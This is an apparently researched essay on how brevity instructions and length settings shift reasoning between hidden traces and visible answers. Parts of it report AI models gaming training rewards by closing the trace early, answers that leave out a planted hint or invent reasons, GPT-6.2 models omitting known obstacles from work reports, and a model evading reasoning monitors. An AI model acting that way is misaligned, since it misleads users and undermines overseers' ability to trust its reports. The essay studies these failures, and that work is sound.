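Telling a model not to reason may not stop it from reasoning privately. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-4B with the same pre-training. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version begins every reply with an open reasoning trace. The researchers gave both versions 500 GSM8K questions, told them to output a single line with the answer and no reasoning, and capped the output at 1,024 tokens.

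Instruct averaged 24 tokens and Thinking averaged 575, with a median of 490.5. The cap may have lowered the Thinking average by cutting off longer replies. Singh and colleagues do not divide the 575 tokens between the trace and the answer, but most are probably in the trace, since each reply begins there. The reasoning therefore stayed in the trace despite the instruction.

In the main experiment, the researchers closed the trace themselves by starting each reply with the thought "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and the closing marker. Anything the model wrote next was therefore part of the visible answer. The figures below are for the Thinking version on 50 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, each of which requires several facts to answer.

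| Trace | Instruction | Median tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Reason step by step | 1,908 | 78% |
| Closed | None | 1,012 | 62% |
| Closed | Answer only | 6 | 56% |

With the trace closed and no instruction about length, the model wrote about half as much as it did with the trace open and a request to reason. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that each channel can partly replace the other. The reasoning disappeared from both places only when the trace was closed and the model was told to give only the answer. Accuracy then fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the gap between 62% and 56% is only three questions.

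Zhang and colleagues' reasoning caps had a similar effect, with models continuing their working in the visible solution after the software stopped the trace.

### When training rewards an empty trace

Training can also move reasoning from the trace into the answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes training programs that tried to teach models to skip unnecessary reasoning by giving correct answers a higher reward when the model had not used its thinking mode. Some identified the mode from the first token alone, so a model could write the closing marker immediately, reason at length in the visible answer and still receive the higher reward. The paper found that one such model, AutoThink, used an extremely high number of tokens on AIME24 in responses that counted as non-thinking.

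The movement can be subtler when no reward depends on the mode. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) further trained three hybrid models on reasoning problems with thinking off. The models became better at competition mathematics in that mode. Liu and Honavar asked whether the models had learned to answer more directly or had started to use the kind of reasoning they already did with thinking on.

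The researchers averaged each original model's internal activations in thinking and non-thinking modes, then subtracted the non-thinking average from the thinking one. This gave a direction from the non-thinking state to the thinking state. As training raised accuracy, it also moved the non-thinking activations along this direction, and the visible text came to contain more phrases typical of reasoning.

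Liu and Honavar then shifted an untrained model's activations in the thinking direction, which reproduced 92–110% of the best accuracy gain from training. In the nine trained versions that had both improved and moved towards thinking, reversing the shift removed 42–79% of the gains. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. Much of the apparent improvement at answering without thinking therefore depended on the model's activations becoming more like those in thinking mode. The experiment covers only competition mathematics, and one direction may not capture every difference between the modes.

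*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reaches a similar view of hybrid models as released, whose non-thinking mode it describes as "a softened form of thinking".

### Visible reasoning that was never in a trace

Some models that have never had a reasoning trace still reason in their answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer. Twenty-one had no thinking mode, and the other eight had theirs switched off. On average, the models wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of their answers to GSM8K and MATH-500. An AI judge found a reasoning step in about two-thirds of these longer answers. The rest mostly contained padding, such as a restatement of the question.

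The wording of the request made a large difference to answer length. Every GSM8K answer was long when the request did not mention working, and a third were still long when the request included "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

The visible working helped the models answer correctly. On MATH-500 questions that they answered at length, the models got 38.0% right. On the same questions, they got 46.9% right when asked to reason step by step, but only 17.7% when the researchers began the answer for them and stopped it after 16 tokens. Models also wrote long answers more often on questions that were hard for other models.

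Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with a thinking mode, behaved the same way with that mode off. It gave long answers to 79% of MATH-500 questions even when asked for only the final answer. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by just 2.7 points, presumably because it was already reasoning. The gain was 16.0 points when compared with the accuracy of its cut-off answers.

### Does a shorter answer lengthen the trace?

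In these studies, reasoning either moves out of the trace or, when the model has no trace, stays in the answer. None of them shows reasoning moving from a shortened answer into a longer trace. A test of that would have to leave the trace on, restrict only the answer and count the tokens in both.

Singh and colleagues left the trace open when they asked the Thinking model for a one-line answer. The model used 575 tokens, fewer than the roughly 1,200 it averaged on 50 GSM8K questions when asked to reason step by step, but the step-by-step run had a higher cap. The one-line instruction prohibited both reasoning and a long answer, so it may have shortened a trace that would otherwise have grown.

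It is harder to rule out that Gemini moved its reasoning into the hidden trace, because its minimal setting may allow some hidden reasoning. When Lei and colleagues told it to answer without reasoning, its accuracy rose by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH. More hidden reasoning could explain the gains, but so could answers that were easier to score. Across the first five conditions, about 13% of Gemini's responses had no answer in the required format, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Lei and colleagues don't report hidden reasoning token counts, which could show whether hidden reasoning increased.

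The question matters more now that, according to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. These models can therefore still reason privately when a user asks for only the answer.

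## Brevity instructions and length settings in deployed products

Developers who build on commercial models can control length with settings as well as prompts. OpenAI has separate settings for the reasoning and the answer. Anthropic has a single effort setting, which on some of its recent models changes the reasoning much more than the length of the reply. Customers of either company can therefore ask for a shorter answer without asking for less reasoning, but very little public data shows whether the reasoning then stays the same.

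### OpenAI's two settings

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had an effort setting and added a verbosity setting, with low, medium and high levels, that steers the default length of the answer (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). An explicit request in the prompt overrides the verbosity setting, so a user who asks for a five-paragraph essay should get five paragraphs at any level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

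The announcement's sample answer to "Why is the sky blue?" is about 90 words long at low verbosity and about 270 at high. The short version still explains why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red, but it leaves out haze, polarised sunglasses and the sky on Mars. OpenAI doesn't give the number of reasoning tokens used for each answer.

OpenAI notes on a help page about response length that the verbosity setting influences the level of detail but doesn't impose a hard limit. Developers who want a hard limit still need the cap on total tokens.

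A post in *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says that the verbosity and reasoning effort settings each become a line of text in the prompt. The verbosity line gives a desired verbosity "for the final answer" on a scale of 1 to 10, with low entered as 1 and high as 5. The effort line gives a number from 0 for none to 256 for high. This is a user's account, not official documentation. If it is accurate, the verbosity setting is itself a brevity instruction that specifies the final answer. The poster found that verbosity was independent of effort, although the thread began with a complaint that low verbosity had no effect when reasoning was off.

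OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still recommends low verbosity for concise responses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers effort in detail but doesn't mention verbosity. It says GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted responses, and advises developers to describe the style they want in the prompt. It also says GPT-6 supports the existing features of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI may well have kept the verbosity setting.

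### Reasoning tokens at each verbosity level

The only public measurement that seems to break down reasoning tokens by verbosity level comes from a personal blog post in Japanese, *GPT-5のリリースに伴うOpenAIの新しいAPI機能を試した* ("I tried the new OpenAI API features that came with GPT-5"). The blogger gave GPT-5 a tool for running Python code and asked it for the current time in Japan. A table in the post compares one run at high verbosity with one at low.

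| | High verbosity | Low verbosity | Saved | Proportional cut | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 256 | 192 | 64 | 25% | 35% |
| Everything else | 181 | 63 | 118 | 65% | 65% |
| Total | 437 | 255 | 182 | 42% | 100% |

Most of the reduction came from outside the reasoning, as intended, but the reasoning also shrank by a quarter. This is weak evidence that the setting shortens reasoning. Every reasoning count in the post is a multiple of 64, so the difference may be a single step in how OpenAI reports the number. Two runs of the same request could also easily differ by that much.

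The "everything else" row also contains little or no prose, because the model replied with a tool call. It wrote Python with comments, a fallback and several date formats at high verbosity, but only a few lines that printed the time at low verbosity.

Another blog post, *Azure OpenAI Service で GPT-5 が利用可能に!開発者目線でのアップデート速報* (2025), shows the same effect when the smaller gpt-5-mini writes a larger program, a Python test for whether a number is prime. The output was 614 tokens at low verbosity, 1,323 at medium and 2,048 at high. These counts include reasoning tokens, which the post does not report separately. At low verbosity, the model wrote a short program that tries possible divisors one by one. At medium, it wrote a more sophisticated test that handles very large numbers, and at high, it wrote three alternative programs with advice on choosing between them.

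A verbosity setting can change what the model builds as well as how much it writes about it. A simpler program probably takes less planning, so the reasoning trace could shrink even if the setting doesn't directly affect reasoning. A better test would use questions with a fixed answer, such as a number, and run each one many times at every verbosity level.

### Anthropic's single effort setting

According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting has five levels, from low to max, and affects all tokens in a response, including explanations, tool calls and thinking. At lower levels, the model tends to make fewer tool calls, start work without announcing it and briefly confirm when it has finished. At higher levels, it may explain its plan first, summarise its changes in detail and write more code comments. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

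On Claude Fable 5.2, the effort setting "barely changes how long the model's replies are", and Anthropic tells developers to change reply length through the prompt. On Claude Opus 5, effort controls how much the model thinks but doesn't reliably shorten its responses. A developer who lowers effort on Opus 5 to get shorter replies may therefore get replies of the same length with less reasoning behind them.

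Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* explains how to shorten the visible text instead. Opus 5 writes longer responses by default than earlier Opus models, but a short instruction to be concise works. The guide suggests different wording for replies, progress updates and files. For progress updates, the model should say in one sentence what it is about to do, then write again only when it finds something important or changes direction.

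The suggested instruction for replies also tells the model to keep "disclaimers and caveats short". Short caveats suit a reader who wants the main point, but someone who sees only the answer may need fuller ones to judge it. Anthropic gives no measurements of how the instruction affects the trace.

Some prompts reduce the reasoning itself. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* advises developers to add "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message to suppress thinking on that turn. Someone who only wanted a shorter answer might easily type something similar. Anthropic warns that the effect depends on the exact wording and that less thinking can reduce quality. It recommends lowering the effort setting first, then comparing how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses and how good its answers are with and without the added instruction.

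Low effort also uses fewer tokens by leaving work undone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the setting affects how much the model checks its work and how far it gets through a task before consulting the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At low effort, the model tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. In a lesson on the chat and Cowork apps, Anthropic similarly describes the result as "briefer thinking and fewer checks". A fall in total tokens after an effort change may therefore come from shorter reasoning, fewer actions or both.

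### When a prompt competes with the effort setting

A small test by Raindrop, a software vendor, also shows that a prompt's wording can affect output length more than the effort setting does. Claude Opus 5 produced 704 tokens in total at low effort with a "think hard" prompt, compared with 662 at high effort without it.

Nearly all of the text the prompt added on Opus 5 was outside the reasoning, whereas on GPT-5.6 Sol about half of it was reasoning, at both low and maximum effort. Some of the visible text may be due to the prompt's instructions to be thorough and check the work carefully, in addition to thinking hard, since a model could reasonably show that checking to the user. Anthropic's suggested phrase for encouraging thinking includes only the instruction to think hard before responding. Raindrop did not test whether that narrower wording would put more of the extra text in the reasoning.

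Raindrop concludes that companies shouldn't rely on the effort setting to control costs, because their users can override it.

### The caveman prompt

The "caveman" prompt, which tells a model to write in telegraphic language, became popular in spring 2026 as a way to save tokens. Its slogan was "why use many token when few token do trick". The project's GitHub page advertised savings of 65%, and about 40,000 people starred it. The prompt's author has since said that it started as a joke and that an earlier figure of about 75% came from preliminary testing. The author also said that the prompt is meant to remove preamble and filler from the visible text, not to reduce hidden reasoning.

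In *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, Cavaglione (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code on 101 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Each task ran once normally and once with the caveman prompt added to the system prompt. Nine tasks had faulty benchmark data, which left 92 pairs of runs.

| | Normal | Caveman | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 86 | 83 | −3 |
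| Average output tokens | 15,300 | 13,200 | −14% |
| Average turns | 42 | 39 | −8% |
| Total cost | $38.06 | $33.66 | −12% |

The loss of three tasks was not statistically significant. Both versions solved the same 79 tasks, while seven others were solved only without the prompt and four only with it, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Cavaglione attributes the small saving to how little prose a coding agent writes. Prose made up 13.3% of the normal output and 9.5% of the caveman output, while the rest was tool calls, file contents and code. Cavaglione therefore treats about 13% as the most the prompt could save and concludes that 14% is roughly the best possible result.

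But the prompt left some of the prose. If the percentages are shares of the average token counts, the reduction breaks down roughly as follows.

| | Normal | Caveman | Saved | Proportional cut | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2,030 | 1,250 | 780 | 38% | 37% |
| Tool calls and code | 13,270 | 11,950 | 1,320 | 10% | 63% |
| Total | 15,300 | 13,200 | 2,100 | 14% | 100% |

Prose shrank by a much larger percentage than tool calls and code, but nearly two-thirds of the tokens saved came from tool calls and code, which the prompt wasn't meant to shorten. The agent also took fewer turns, so it seems to have done slightly less work and described it more briefly. Some of that difference may be due to chance.

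None of these figures measures the reasoning separately. Cavaglione doesn't say whether Haiku's thinking was on, or whether the output totals included it. Prose and structured output add up to 100%, so thinking isn't a separate category. If thinking was on, it may have been counted as prose, or included in the totals but left out of the percentages. In the second case, the estimates in the table above would be wrong. The test therefore can't confirm the author's statement that the prompt doesn't change the reasoning. The prompt could even lengthen the reasoning if the model privately drafts a normal sentence and then rewrites it in caveman style.

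Output grew in 34% of the pairs and doubled in one. In that pair, the normal run made 24 tool calls and stopped when the test passed. The caveman run made 69 because it went on to search the rest of the code and edit a second file that didn't need changing. Cavaglione argues that a model told to be terse often uses the saved tokens for other things, especially more exploration.

The data don't establish that. Each version ran only once on each task, and an agent can work through the same task very differently on two attempts, even with identical prompts. The savings were spread almost symmetrically around zero, which is what large random variation and a small average effect would produce. Running the normal version twice on each task would show how often output grows without any change to the prompt.

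The prompt made the agent's work harder to follow. On one task where both versions wrote a 13-line patch, the normal run included 20 passages of explanation and the caveman run included two. Cavaglione recommends the prompt for companies that run thousands of automated jobs, but not for individual users, who would save little and lose the text that explains what the model is doing.

### The word limits in Claude Code

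In April 2026, Anthropic tried a more precise instruction in Claude Code. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be verbose, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt to counter this, telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response. As worded, the line allowed only the final response to run longer if the task required more detail.

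Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Some users had already been complaining about Claude Code for other reasons. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20 and concluded that they had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

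The stated limits were only on visible text, but the model became worse at its task, which makes this the clearest public case of an instruction about visible length affecting an agent's work. Removing single lines is a reasonable way to find the cause, and the same drop appeared on two models. But this was one evaluation among several, and Anthropic didn't publish its size, its normal variation, or whether the 3% drop was relative or in percentage points.

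Anthropic did not publish separate counts of reasoning, interim text and final responses, so the reason for the drop is unknown. The model may have treated the limits as a general request for brevity and used fewer reasoning tokens. It may also have made fewer tool calls and checked less of its work, as models do at low effort.

Or the model may have needed the interim text. What an agent writes between tool calls stays in the conversation, where the model can refer to it later, so a 25-word limit could remove useful notes. The model would then use as many reasoning tokens as before, or more to compensate. The final response is less likely to be the cause in a single coding task, because the model writes it after finishing the code.

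A separate bug in Claude Code shows how much an agent can depend on its earlier text. Claude Code normally keeps the model's past reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each change. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that discarded older reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. This makes it more plausible that losing interim text could also hurt. But because Claude Code normally keeps past reasoning, the trace should have preserved many of the same notes while the word limits were in force.

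Anthropic had also cut the reasoning directly that spring. On March 4, it lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests before the release had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 after users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The harm from shortening visible text, by contrast, emerged only when Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations. The company now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

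## What the reasoning says and the visible answer leaves out

Token counts show how much text a model cut, but not whether that text mattered. Losing 200 words of padding matters less than losing the one sentence that gives the real reason for a conclusion. Researchers therefore have to compare what the trace and the answer say. Two studies from March 2026 do this for one kind of content, a hint that changed the model's answer. Both used an ordinary multiple-choice prompt and neither varied a brevity instruction, so they show what answers leave out but not whether a request to be brief makes this worse.

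### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted a test that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had published in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The researcher keeps the case only if the model's answer changed to the option in the hint.
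4. The researcher searches the trace and the visible answer separately for a mention of the hint.

The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it very probably caused the change in the answer. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint therefore leaves out something that decided the answer. A model can also change its answer by chance, but Young reduced this risk by turning off random sampling.

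Young used six hints. One said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C, and another that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. Others put C in a metadata tag marked as the answer key, said that an automated grader expected C, or said that C came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The last added no text but reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first.

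Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. They switched to the suggested answer in about a third of the runs with a text hint (10,276 of 29,880). Reordering the options rarely had this effect.

### Where the models mention the hint

Young compared the trace with the answer by searching both texts for keywords associated with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The table shows the percentage of influenced cases with a match in each text, for the eight models for which the paper gives both rates.

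| Model | Hint mentioned in trace | Hint mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

On average, the twelve models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. Every model mentioned it more often in the trace. The gap was smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, but a fifth of its answers still did not mention the hint that had changed them.

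Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted nearly the same set of cases by where the mention appeared.

| Hint mentioned in | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In these cases, 67% of the answers and 12% of the traces don't mention the hint. Reading the answers as well as the traces adds almost no further mentions. The hint appears only in the answer in 48 cases, compared with about 420 expected if mentions in the two places were unrelated.

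Where the model mentioned the hint varied with the type of hint. It mentioned the professor's opinion in both the trace and the visible answer in 58.8% of cases, and only in the trace in 38.7%. When the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, it mentioned the hint only in the trace in 72.2% of cases.

Trace length hardly differed between the groups. The median trace was 4,832 tokens when both the trace and the answer mentioned the hint, 4,276 when only the trace did, and 4,348 when neither did. Young found no significant difference between the first two groups within each model.

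Comparisons between models show a similar pattern. In *Lie to Me*, a language model judged whether each trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate was 84.9% for gpt-oss-120b, whose median trace was 951 tokens, and 56.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose median trace was four times as long. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it. A short trace can therefore still disclose the hint. But these traces were short because of the model or the question, and a model that shortens its trace on request might cut different material.

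### Bare letters and invented reasons

The length of the answer may matter more than the length of the trace, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* does not report answer lengths. Young read more than 60 cases closely, though, and found that the models with the largest gaps usually answered with a single letter. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out in its trace that the answer was A, noted that the answer key listed C, and chose C, giving "C" as its visible answer.

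A one-letter answer doesn't mention the hint because it contains no explanation at all, true or false. The prompt told models to "select exactly one answer", and some may have read this as a request for the letter alone. If so, part of the gap reflects how models format multiple-choice answers, and it might shrink on questions that call for a paragraph.

The score of 0.0% for gpt-oss-120b is probably an example of visible answers leaving out what the reasoning says. Young counts 447 bare answers among 452 cases in which this model followed the grader hint. A table in the same paper lists only 422 such cases, so the exact count is uncertain. In an example with another hint, the model wrote in its trace that the answer came from unauthorized access, then replied with just the letter B.

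Longer answers left things out too. Step-3.5-Flash once wrote that its choice was correct "as indicated by the provided answer key", without saying that the key was supposedly stolen. On the same question, about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 gave a medical reason for option B in its trace but argued for option D, the one in the hint, in its visible answer. It supported D with an explanation about diluted urine that Young could not find anywhere in the trace.

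That paragraph would mislead a reader who sees only the answer more than a letter alone would, because it gives a reason the model did not use. Asking for a longer answer would not necessarily have helped. DeepSeek-R1 is still one of the more candid models overall, so a model that usually writes full answers can be candid in most of them and invent reasons in others.

Young also quotes a gpt-oss-120b trace in which the model planned not to state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence of active concealment. The quote shows the model deciding what to leave out, but the stated reason is clarity, and one example can't show how often this happens.

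### How reliable the counts are

Keyword matching can overcount or undercount mentions of the hint. Some keywords are ordinary words, such as "source", "pattern", "evaluation" and "consistent". A trace thousands of tokens long could easily contain one of them without referring to the hint. A one-letter answer could not, so these false matches would exaggerate the gap between the trace and the answer.

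The search also misses paraphrases. Step-3.5-Flash's reference to "the provided answer key" reveals where the answer came from but contains none of the four keywords for the stolen-key hint. Qwen3.5-27B once wrote that it had to choose D to satisfy "the automated grading system". Young quotes this as an example of openness, but the passage contains none of the keywords for the grader hint ("grader", "scoring" and "evaluation"). These misses make answers look less open about the hints than they are. They can't explain the result for gpt-oss-120b if nearly all of its answers were single letters.

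Mentioning a hint is also different from saying that it decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Claude Sonnet 4 read the traces and judged that the answer depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases overall and in 53.9% of those with the professor hint. A looser method, which relied first on matching phrases, gave 97.3% for the professor hint. Many traces apparently mention the professor without giving the professor's view as the reason for the answer. Sonnet judged only the traces, so there is no comparable figure for the visible answers under the stricter standard.

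Truncation is a smaller problem. About 6.5% of responses reached the output token limit, which could have cut off an answer before it mentioned the hint. Young reports that 65.6% of these cases fell in the trace-only group, compared with 47.4% of the rest. Those figures can't both be right, because together they would give an overall rate of about 49%, not 55.4%. But even if every truncated case had been in the trace-only group, removing them would lower the overall rate only to about 52%.

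The absolute rates depend heavily on how the hints are worded. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's trace acknowledged the hint 39% of the time, while Young's figure, using the Sonnet judge, is 74.8%. Young used more explicit hints, and the model or the judging criteria may also have differed. The direction of the gap between trace and answer is much more certain than its size.

### Obstacles left out of a report

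In November 2026, OpenAI found a more practical kind of omission than leaving out an artificial planted hint, when it tested two new models on tasks they could not complete properly. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, both models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which presents such omissions as more than a matter of style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's overview as saying that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles when reporting their work".

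Someone who receives such a report may use work that rests on a file the model never opened.

OpenAI says its new models do better on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI's developer guide describes Astra as more concise by default and suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise". A developer who keeps such a prompt may be asking an already concise model to write even less.

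The two changes appeared together in models that also differ from GPT-6 Astra in many other ways, so one may not have caused the other. A model that writes shorter reports might drop the obstacles along with other details, but a lower output token count doesn't have to mean a shorter report, because output tokens also include reasoning and tool calls. A model that tends to present its work as successful could also fail to mention a missing file in a report of any length.

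Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can report these obstacles when prompted differently. The improvement doesn't show why the models left the obstacles out, because added instructions could help a model that is too terse as well as one that hides its failures.

A monitor that can read the trace might find the obstacle there. But according to the overview quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so the trace may not always contain what the report omits.

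### An experiment that would test brevity

To learn whether brevity causes omissions, researchers would have to vary the brevity instruction and keep everything else the same. Each task would need to contain something that the model ought to disclose, such as a misleading hint or a missing file. The model would do each task many times, with the instruction assigned at random:

- no mention of length
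- "be brief", with no target named
- a short answer, with reasoning left alone
- short reasoning, with the answer left alone
- a short answer that must still report anything that affected the result

The researchers would record the lengths of the trace and the answer, and check both for the disclosure. The questions should need answers of at least a sentence or two, because a one-letter answer can't be shortened. Anthropic's suggested wording for Claude Opus 5, which asks for short disclaimers and caveats, would also be worth testing because developers may well be using it.

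The hint test counts only runs in which the model followed the hint, and a brevity instruction could change how often that happens. Suppose a model follows the hint in 30 of 100 normal runs and admits it in 15 of those 30. With a brevity instruction, it might reason less, follow the hint in 50 runs and admit it in 25. The disclosure rate would be 50% both times, but the number of answers that omit the hint's influence would rise from 15 to 25. Researchers should therefore also report omissions as a share of all hinted runs. Tests with a missing file avoid this problem because the file is missing in every run.

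A second version could separate the brevity instruction's effect on the answer from its effect on the trace. With an open-weight model, researchers could save one finished trace, then have the model write several answers from it, some with the instruction and some without. All the answers would share the same trace, so any difference in what they left out would come from how the model wrote them.

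None of this would need to be large or expensive. *Lie to Me* produced about 850 influenced cases per model. With that many in each of two conditions, a simple comparison would usually detect a change of about seven percentage points from a rate of 50%. Young paid $48.99 to have Sonnet judge all 10,276 traces. At that price, judging both the trace and the answer in two conditions would cost about $200, not including running the models.

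## Why a model might shorten the visible answer first

Published results suggest that asking a model to be brief shortens its visible answer by a larger percentage than its reasoning trace. The evidence is not conclusive, because the large cuts to answers and the small cuts to traces come mostly from different models and prompts. If the pattern is real, it has at least five possible causes: the ordinary meaning of the request, how training grades the trace and the answer, the value of reasoning tokens, the order in which the model writes the two parts, and habits left by reinforcement learning. Several could act at once, and none requires the model to intend to hide anything.

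### What the person asking means

Someone who tells a colleague to be brief wants a short reply and doesn't mind how long the colleague thinks about it. A model trained on human conversation would probably learn the same meaning. In that case, shortening the answer but not the reasoning trace is what the user asked for.

Mentioning the reasoning in the request only partly moves the cut there. When Huang and colleagues asked seven models for concise reasoning, the median cut to the trace was under 20%, and even the best wording that Carlon and colleagues tried removed only 37%. Those requests were clear, so something else must have limited the cuts.

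The meaning of "be brief" also depends on who is asking and why. In the runs compared in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. Deleting the entire visible answer would typically save about 5% of that spending, so a shorter answer does little for a customer who wants to save money. If models follow the ordinary meaning of the instruction, they should shorten the answer when the prompt mentions a small screen and the reasoning when it mentions a token bill.

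### What training grades

If the reward for following instructions depends only on the visible text, a model can learn to obey length limits there without learning to obey them in the trace.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes in unusual detail how the model was graded. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It based the harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary. A third reward measured the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek added this reward because an earlier version of the model mixed languages, even though it slightly reduced performance.

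The language reward allows a rough check of this explanation. On the ReasonIF benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 obeyed the language rule in every trace but never produced a trace in JSON or in capitals. The language rule was the only one of the three that its developer had rewarded in the trace. This evidence is only suggestive, because every model Kwon and colleagues tested scored higher on the language rule than on the other two, so that rule may be easier. They too suspect that the cause is the training pipeline, which puts little emphasis on the traces themselves.

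Anthropic also appears to have intended not to grade reasoning traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the times when training did put pressure on traces as mistakes.

Some training directly rewards models for following length instructions. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check constraints such as response length, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives each constraint a checking function and adds up the rewards. If the code checks only the answer, the model learns to shorten the answer, but if it also counts the reasoning trace, tokens are usually easier to save there because the trace is much longer.

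Other training makes the answer short from the start. One training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to put its reasoning in the trace and "provide only the final answer" in the answer tags.

Grading the answer doesn't necessarily train a model to be brief, however. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness judge on pairs of responses with comparable lengths, to keep length from influencing its judgments. This kind of reward improves answers without specifically rewarding shorter ones.

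### What each token is worth

Most language models write from left to right, so a token can influence only the text that follows it. Reasoning written before the answer can change it, but an explanation written afterward can't. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a structured reasoning prompt lost its benefit when the model had to state its conclusion first. If training rewards only correct answers, reasoning tokens can therefore help earn that reward in a way that later explanatory tokens can't.

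Suppose the trace has R tokens, the answer has A tokens, and the two share a limit of B. Let V(R, A) be the value of the whole response. If the best split leaves room for both, it satisfies this condition:

∂V/∂R = ∂V/∂A, with R + A = B

One more token of reasoning must add as much value as one more token of answer. Otherwise, moving a token from one to the other would improve the response.

The following invented example gives the value, in points, of each successive block of 100 tokens.

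| Block | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | – | – | – | – |

With a limit of 1,200 tokens, all twelve blocks fit. With a limit of 900, the best choice is to drop the three least valuable blocks, which are the last two of the answer and the last one of the reasoning. This shortens the answer by 50% and the reasoning by 12.5%. With a limit of 600, one answer block and five reasoning blocks remain. The answer block is kept because it states the result.

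The answer shrinks faster here because its value levels off sooner. The condition alone doesn't guarantee that the answer will shrink faster. If V were 3 ln R + ln A, the best split would always be R = 3A, so a tighter limit would shrink both channels by the same percentage.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, derive a version of the condition for a system with two passes. The model reasons for up to r tokens. If it hasn't finished, a second pass reads the partial reasoning and writes an answer of up to a tokens. For a fixed total, the best split satisfies:

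f(r) × (C − E) = (1 − F(r)) × (∂E/∂a − ∂E/∂r)

F(r) is the probability that the reasoning finishes within r tokens, and f(r) is the rate at which that probability rises. C is the accuracy when the reasoning finishes, and E is the accuracy when the second pass works from partial reasoning. The left side is the gain from letting more reasoning finish. The right side is the net loss from taking a token away from the answer when the reasoning is unfinished.

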